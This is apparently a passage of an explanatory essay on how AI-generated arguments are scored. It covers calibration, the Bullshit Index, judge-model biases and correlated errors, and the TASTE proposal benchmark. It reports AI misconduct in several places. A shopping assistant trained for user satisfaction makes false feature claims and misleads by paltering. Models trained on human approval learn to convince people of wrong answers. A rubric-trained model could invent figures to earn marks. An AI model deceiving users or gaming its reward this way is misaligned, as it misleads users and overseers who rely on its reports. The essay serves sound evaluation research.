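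### Does confidence match accuracy?

If a model gives its confidence as a number, a grader can compare the number with what happens. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the statements it considers 80% likely turn out to be true. The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from the outcomes:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the statement turned out to be true and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that the town will have fewer than 200 crashes next year, 80% that the council will keep the cameras and 60% that a neighbouring town will install some. The first two happen and the third doesn't:

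Brier score = (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.6²) / 3 = 0.41 / 3 = 0.14

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from a research organisation, recommends testing calibration with proper scoring rules, a family that includes the Brier score. Under such a rule, a model gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. If it believes q and states p, its expected Brier score is:

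q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q. If a model's credence in a claim is 70%, its expected score under that credence is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If 70% of a set of statements are true, a model that assigns each a 70% probability of being true is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. Another model might split the statements into two equal groups, one 90% true and the other 50% true, and assign those probabilities. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its score is better, at 0.17, because it distinguishes likely statements from doubtful ones.

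The Brier score can only be used on questions whose answers are eventually established. We will learn the number of crashes next year, but we may never learn whether the cameras prevented crashes in 2025, because nobody can observe the same town in the same year without cameras. A grader could use the finding of a later, better study as the outcome, but the score would then depend on that study being right. A single outcome also reveals little about a single argument, because claims that deserve 90% confidence should still be wrong one time in ten. The score therefore becomes informative only over many questions.

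### Indifference to the truth

A model can also state things more confidently than its own estimates justify. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measure this with an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth. Their Bullshit Index compares what a model claims with what it appears to believe:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

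r = (m₁ − m₀) / s × √(q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. A belief is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked privately whether a statement is true. The model's average belief is m₁ for statements it presents to the user as true and m₀ for those it presents as false. s is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it presents as true.

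Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. If it presents the first two as true and the others as false, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it presents the first and third as true instead, r falls to 0.16 and the index rises to 0.84. A model that systematically lied would have a low index, like an honest one, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs, only in reverse. The formula gives no result for a model that presents everything as true, since m₀ then has no value, even though such a model could be completely indifferent to the truth.

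Liang and colleagues used the index to study the effects of training a model for user satisfaction. In their main test, a shopping assistant based on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered questions about whether a product had a particular feature. When its product information didn't mention the feature, the assistant claimed the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before the training and 84.5% afterwards. When the information showed that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The index rose by 0.285. The model's private answers changed much less than its claims, so the training had apparently made it less likely to report the facts rather than less able to identify them.

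They also had a judge model, o3-mini, look for four kinds of bullshit in assistants' answers. To check the judge, ten people assessed each of 30 conversations for each category.

| Category | Meaning | Agreement among people (alpha) | Judge's agreement with the majority (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent wording with little substance | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead | 0.11 | 0.39 |
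| Weasel words | Vague phrases that avoid commitment | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Unverified claims | Confident statements without evidence | 0.18 | 0.80 |

In one case of paltering, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The trained model recommended the cheapest vacuum and said it "may" meet the requirement, without mentioning that its filter type was unknown. Paltering also became more harmful after the training. The associated loss to customers, measured by how well their purchases suited them, rose from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss from unverified claims hardly changed.

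An alpha of 0.03 to 0.18 means that people barely agreed beyond chance. A majority of ten is more reliable than one person, but not always reliable enough. By a standard formula, the average of ten people's ratings has a reliability of about 0.69 when alpha is 0.18, but only 0.24 when it is 0.03. A new panel might reach quite different verdicts on weasel words, in which case the judge's agreement with the first panel would mean little. The judge matched the majority in every case where at least 80% of people agreed, but those were probably the easiest cases.

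Low agreement on paltering is understandable, because people saw only the conversation, not the assistant's private information. Someone who doesn't know that a car's engine misfires can't tell that a sales pitch has left that out.

One set of published figures also contains a mistake. For GPT-4o mini, Liang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.48 and an index of 0.952, but that correlation would give an index of 0.52. All six pairs in the set fit the formula if the correlations are divided by ten, so the decimal points in the correlations are probably misplaced. The mistake doesn't affect the results for the shopping assistant.

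The Bullshit Index measures whether a model's claims match its beliefs, without testing whether the evidence supports those beliefs. A model misled by the fall in crashes could make the speed-camera mistake and still have a low index, as long as it reported its belief honestly.

### Does the answer include contrary evidence?

Venkit and colleagues also tested whether answers to debate questions covered both sides. Many of the questions favor one side, such as one asking why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. They counted an answer as one-sided unless it had at least one statement for the position in the question and one against. By this definition, 54.7% of GPT-5 Deep Research's answers were one-sided, as were 94.8% of Copilot Think Deeper's.

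An answer counted as overconfident if it was one-sided and its tone was as confident as possible. None of Copilot's answers met both conditions, although nearly all were one-sided. Cautious wording therefore doesn't guarantee that a reader will learn about the other side.

The test for one-sidedness is easy to pass and sometimes unfair. A report with 30 statements for a position and one weak statement against it passes. An answer that correctly rejects a false assumption can fail, because all its statements are on the same side. The test would also miss the main fault in the speed-camera answer if that answer added a sentence about the cost of the cameras. Cost is a point against the cameras, but not evidence against the claim that they prevented crashes.

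A stricter test could give a second model only the answer's conclusion and have it search for the best evidence against that conclusion. A grader would then check whether the answer deals with that evidence. In the speed camera example, the second model would have a good chance of finding the neighbouring towns' figures, because comparing similar towns is an obvious way to test the conclusion. This would take more work than scoring the text alone. The grader would also still have to judge how much each finding matters, because an answer shouldn't lose marks for ignoring weak objections.

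### Scoring what a reader would conclude

All four questions depend on what the answer claims, and an answer can imply claims it doesn't state. Forethought proposes a test for this called "pedantic mode". A program would list every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the model, then check each one against sources. The model would lose marks for any statement that a reader could take in a false sense, even if another reading was true.

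Such a list could include "these figures are good evidence that the cameras worked", which ordinary extractors tend to miss. Models may be able to compile the list, since Yi found them good at inferring what a reader would take from a misleading message. Checking the claim is harder, because the grader would again have to judge whether the figures support that conclusion.

Forethought hasn't reported any results for pedantic mode. A first test would be whether careful readers list the same claims, and the low agreement about paltering suggests they often might not. The penalty could also lead models to hedge everything. Forethought would counter this with a separate clarity score that penalises hedging when it obscures the model's position.

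It also proposes a "flip test", which changes who holds a view but leaves everything else the same. A tester could ask about the cameras first as a resident who likes them and then as one who doesn't. If only the second resident gets a request for a comparison with other towns, the model is applying two standards of evidence. The tester doesn't have to decide which standard is right.

### Who sets the standard?

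Most other tests do require that decision, and fields differ in the evidence they can gather. A drug regulator can insist on randomised trials, but a historian can't, and road-safety researchers can rarely choose at random which towns install cameras. Under GRADE's starting rule, most road-safety evidence would start with a rating of "low". A model that followed the rule would therefore write "may" even about well-designed comparisons, which a road-safety researcher might reasonably find too cautious.

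Even within one field, the standard depends on the decision. If crashes happen independently, the 95% confidence interval for the fall from 200 to 150 crashes is about 7% to 39%. GRADE's users lower the rating for imprecision if this interval includes the smallest effect that matters. Leaving the neighbouring towns aside, if a 5% fall would justify the cameras, the whole interval is above the threshold and the rating stays at low. If the cameras would need a fall of at least 10% to be justified, the interval includes the threshold, so the rating drops to very low and the correct wording changes from "may reduce crashes" to "very uncertain".

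For disputed subjects, Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust, or marking the subject as controversial. Letting users choose allows for real differences between fields, but the speed-camera answer would then score highly for a user who trusted only the council's press office. Critics saw the same relativism in Toulmin's view of warrants.

A benchmark can avoid some of these disputes by stating its standards and scoring each answer under more than one. If an answer gets the same verdict under a medical standard and a road-safety standard, nobody needs to choose between them. The speed-camera answer would fail under both, because road-safety researchers, like medical researchers, would want to know what happened in towns without cameras. If the verdicts differ, the benchmark should report both, because a single score would hide the reason for the difference.

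## How far can argument scores be trusted?

A benchmark can state its standard of evidence clearly and still produce misleading scores, because the judge applying the standard can make errors. A score is repeatable if the same argument gets about the same score each time. It has measurement validity if it measures what its designers want to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) links these properties to two kinds of error. Random errors, such as giving the same argument a 4 one day and a 3 the next, make scores less repeatable. Systematic errors, such as adding a point for every long answer, reduce measurement validity, and repeating the measurement doesn't reveal them.

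A judge model might score the speed-camera answer a hundred times and give it 5 out of 5 every time because the answer is clear and full of exact figures. The scores would be consistent but wrong. Chehbouni and colleagues found that research on judge models had mostly tested consistency and paid much less attention to validity.

### Whose ratings does a judge match?

Researchers usually validate a judge model by showing that its scores correlate with people's ratings. But those ratings depend on who gives them and on the instructions. For SummEval, a popular collection of rated news summaries, people compared five summaries at a time and rated the fluency of each from 1 to 5. Chehbouni and colleagues found later papers that gave judge models a different definition of fluency, or none, and used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. The judge models were therefore given a somewhat different task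 from the human raters.

In SummEval, three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found that one judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't answering at random. The experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did, and a judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. A developer could therefore call the same judge fairly good or useless, depending on which group's ratings they used.

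The choice of raters probably matters at least as much for arguments. Residents who like the cameras and researchers who study road safety might each rate the speed-camera answer consistently but disagree with each other. A judge that matched the residents' ratings would seem valid until someone compared it with the researchers' ratings.

### Order, length and the choice of judge

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, audited eight judges from two Chinese model families, Qwen3 and MiniMax. On 419 pairs of answers chosen to be hard for judges, reversing the order of the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. Harmless padding also swayed the judges, with a measured bias of 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for MiniMax.

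Better judges were less biased, but when two more models were included for comparison, a different judge came first on each of the three sets of paired answers. Qwen3's accuracy on the hard pairs rose from 46% at 1.7 billion parameters to 68% at 32 billion, but on another set it was 78% at the smaller size and 77% at the larger. Replacing a benchmark's judge can change a model's score even if the model's answers stay the same.

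These were mostly general chatbot answers, but in *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) included argumentative essays by school students, which judges scored from 1 to 6. They paraphrased the essays, changed their length or altered the spacing, and checked whether each new version got the expected score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the four judges, gave the expected score to only 40% of the paraphrased essays. But that was four of ten essays, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. The errors were also small. Across the essay tests, the four judges' scores differed from the expected ones by 0.23 to 0.48 points on average and correlated with them at 0.90 to 0.96.

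Even with a correlation that high, a judge's bias can decide which model wins. Suppose two models write equally good arguments, with a standard deviation of 1 point in quality. One model writes longer arguments, and the judge adds 0.3 points to each of them for length. The judge's scores would still correlate at 0.99 with the true quality. With 200 arguments from each model, the standard error of the difference in mean scores is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1. The false lead of 0.3 is three times the standard error, so it would usually count as statistically significant.

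*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also reports that, for most measures of agreement on rating scales, the risk of a false winner was still high at an agreement of 0.90 and returned to normal only above 0.99. It proposes having people grade some of the same answers and using the differences between their grades and the judge's to correct the comparison.

### Errors that judges share

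A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth roughly this many independent judges:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of r = 0.391 between judges' errors, which made its nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges labelled something a contradiction when it wasn't.

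In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of the ten main judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so together the judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Errors were even more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between systems, one system seemed significantly better only if the analysis ignored these shared errors.

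Asking one judge several times helps least. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 when they asked Qwen3 repeatedly about the hard pairs. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes that clustered errors can raise a standard reliability coefficient, so the judge with the higher coefficient isn't necessarily the more accurate one.

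*Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. When judges score arguments, that set should include some arguments whose main fault is a missing fact.

### How noise hides a relationship

As with LMCA, random errors in human ratings limit how good any judge can appear. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that comes from real differences in quality. If two scores measure the same quality and their random errors are unrelated, their expected correlation is:

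correlation = √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

Noise limits how strongly two scores can correlate, even when they measure the same thing. The limit is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 give √0.40, or 0.63. If a judge's scores and the ratings they are compared with have these reliabilities, a correlation of 0.5 may greatly understate how good the judge is. Dividing by the limit gives 0.5 / 0.63 = 0.79, an estimate of the correlation without noise.

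Averaging ratings from more people raises the limit. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the average of four people's ratings has a reliability of (4 × 0.5) / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8. The limit then rises from 0.63 to 0.80.

The division is safe only if the judge and the raters make unrelated errors. If both prefer long answers, that preference raises their correlation, and the division inflates that correlation further. The division also can't show whether the raters were judging the right quality. Narayanan notes that both SummEval groups look sound by this method, even though the judge agreed with only one of them.

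Noise also makes it hard to interpret a failure to find a relationship. In the Human Rights Court study, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09. If that is the reliability of one student's ratings, even a perfect measure of the same quality would correlate with them at only 0.3.

### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can judge proposals for research on AI safety, a field that tries to reduce the risks from AI. A proposal is not quite an argument, but judging one involves weighing reasons without an answer key. They built the test in four steps:

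1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions.
2. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Each proposal had four raters.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. They allowed each proposal in at most ten pairs.

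This left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. For each pair, a model had to pick the proposal the researcher preferred. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 77% by comparing the labels with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussions.

The 77% applies to unusually clear cases. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed on 53% of pairs of proposals for the same question, barely better than chance. Discussion raised agreement with outsiders from 59% to 68% when the rater had strong confidence, but lowered it from 49% to 42% when the rater had medium confidence.

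We can't conclude much about any one model from only 92 pairs. Someone who guessed on every pair would usually score between 40% and 60%, and Claude Fable 5's score is at the upper edge of that range. It was also the highest of many scores, and the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. The models' average was 52%, and their scores were spread about as widely as guessers' scores would be.

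Some further evidence suggests that Claude Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. With more reasoning, its accuracy rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time. But both versions used the same pairs, so the second result is only partly independent of the first. The wording of the prompt made a similar difference for Claude Opus 5, which scored 51% when asked to predict the researchers' preferences and 62% when asked for its own.

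Treating the pairs as independent, as these calculations do, probably understates the uncertainty, because many pairs share a proposal and two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels. The human estimate of 77% is also uncertain, ranging from 70% to 82% under different ways of choosing which pairs to drop. Still, 77% is far above the models' average, so the set gives better evidence of a gap between people and typical models than of any ranking among the models.

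When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. This could easily be bad luck, since random guessing on 92 pairs would score 45% or less about one time in six. If the below-chance score held on a much larger set, it would mean the model tends to prefer what the experts reject.

Baig and colleagues found one habit in the models that could have this effect. They told both the researchers and the models to ignore how well a proposal answered the original question. But when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations still relied mainly on the fit with that question. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but on only 18 pairs, so the gain was about three pairs.

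The labels also have limits. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post about *TASTE* estimates that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and questions whether that is enough to form a considered opinion. According to Baig and colleagues, 17% of the researchers' disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal, 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. More careful reading would prevent the misreadings but not the other two kinds of disagreement, which weren't errors.

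Agreeing with experts is also different from being right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured research skill by results instead. Models designed a series of experiments for eight AI research tasks, while a separate model wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't contradict the results on proposals, because Opus 5.5 is a newer model, and designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing the problem. But a model that often disagrees with experts' preferences could still be good at research.

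### When a score becomes a training target

A flawed score does more harm as a training target than as a measurement. A judge that overrates padded arguments will misjudge some of the arguments it scores, but a model trained on that judge's scores will learn to pad every argument it writes.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed a similar effect with human graders in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). After training on human approval, their models became better at convincing people but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. Some of the arguments for wrong answers cited only favourable evidence or contained subtle causal fallacies, much like the speed-camera answer. The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues studied also made more false claims after training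 for user satisfaction.

Rubrics might reduce this problem, since a list of specific checks leaves less room for general persuasiveness to affect the score. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on medical and scientific questions, with a separate rubric for each question. The model did better on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, than one trained on single overall ratings. But HealthBench also uses rubrics and a judge model, so the result doesn't show whether the answers would mislead fewer readers. In Kim and Yang's 2026 experiments with TRACE, the model's reasoning deteriorated when TRACE was the only reward, which is more direct evidence of the danger.

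Training on a rubric can also reward a model for making things up. If a model earns a mark for comparing the town with similar towns, it can invent the figures, and a judge that reads only the answer can't tell that they're invented.

Developers can look for such tricks by testing the trained model with graders that weren't used to train it. Baig and colleagues suggest using their pairs as one such test. It would detect only large changes, because an improvement of five percentage points on 92 pairs amounts to fewer than five extra correct answers. A second judge model is a weaker check than it seems, because it may share the first one's errors. Human experts are safer, if they have time to check the facts.

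### The case for argument scores

Defenders of argument scores can reply that comparisons are often useful even when individual scores are not. If a judge gives every argument half a point too much, the extra half-point disappears when one compares two arguments. Random mistakes also matter less over many comparisons. Suppose model A writes the better argument in a share w of pairs, and the judge picks the better argument with probability a. The judge will then prefer A in this share of pairs:

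share won by A = wa + (1 − w)(1 − a)

Suppose model A's argument is better in 70% of pairs, and the judge picks the better argument only 60% of the time. A then wins 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the comparisons. This understates A's lead, but 1,000 pairs would usually be enough to show that A is ahead. With a judge that is right 77% of the time, A would win 61%, and about 140 pairs would give equally strong evidence.

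This reply works only if the judge's mistakes don't favour either model. If the judge prefers long arguments and model B writes longer ones, B may win, and comparing more pairs will only make the wrong result look more certain.

Judges also do well on narrow questions. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 older models on eight yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an answer encourages harm or agrees with a reference text. With a suitable prompt, GPT-4o and several open models closely matched the human labels. Only one person labelled the 534 examples, so the result shows agreement with that person. It still suggests that a judge could reliably answer narrow questions about an argument, such as whether the speed-camera answer gives figures for any other town.

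People can also agree about arguments, at least when they have good instructions such as ReportLogic's rubrics. Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but both sides often accept that certain arguments are important, which is why textbooks mostly teach arguments.

Factuality scores also depend on debatable choices. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, for example, checking claims against a different source changed the models' ranking. Choosing a source is a judgment, like choosing a rubric for argument scores, so it would be inconsistent to reject only argument scores for that reason. But this doesn't make argument scores valid, so their designers still have to test them.

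### What a convincing validation would contain

A convincing study would start with matched texts that differ by one planted flaw. Both versions might report that crashes fell just as much in neighbouring towns as in the town with cameras. The first would conclude that the town's figures don't show whether the cameras worked, while the second would conclude that the cameras prevented crashes. A valid score should be lower for the second version. The study should also include cases where the flawed argument reaches a true conclusion, so that a judge can't succeed just by knowing the answer.

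ReportLogic's planted defects are a good model, but a study needs enough examples to measure each kind of flaw separately. About 100 pairs per flaw would give a detection rate accurate to within ten percentage points, and about 400 would make it accurate to within five.

Testers should then change the same texts in ways that shouldn't affect the score, such as paraphrasing, padding, reformatting or changing the order of presentation. How much the score changes matters more than whether it changes. If the planted flaw lowers a score by 0.6 points and padding raises it by 0.05, the score could still be useful. If padding raises it by 0.5, making a flawed argument longer can restore most of the points it lost. Repeating the test with other judges would show how far the result depends on one model.

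Independent experts from several institutions should rate the texts without seeing the judge's scores. They shouldn't have written the rubric or the arguments. For the speed-camera texts, the panel should include people who know road safety as well as people who study reasoning, because someone who knows what a good study contains will more easily notice a missing comparison. Several people should rate each text so that the researchers can estimate how much of the disagreement is noise. The researchers should also keep the ratings from before any discussion and record why people disagreed.

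Finally, the study should test whether the scores predict readers' later errors, which Chehbouni and colleagues call predictive validity. Researchers could choose questions that later evidence has settled, such as whether cameras reduced crashes in a trial that assigned them to roads at random. They would give each reader a high-scoring or low-scoring argument that uses only evidence from before the question was settled, then ask how likely the conclusion is to be true. If the score is valid, readers of the high-scoring arguments should make fewer errors and be less confident when they are wrong.

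Testing whether high-scoring arguments mislead fewer readers would take many readers and many questions, because a good argument from limited evidence can still lead to a false conclusion. If 40% of readers reach the wrong conclusion after a low-scoring argument and 30% after a high-scoring one, a study would need about 350 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should also match the arguments for length and style. Otherwise, readers might be responding to clearer writing, and the study would provide little evidence about whether the score measures reasoning.
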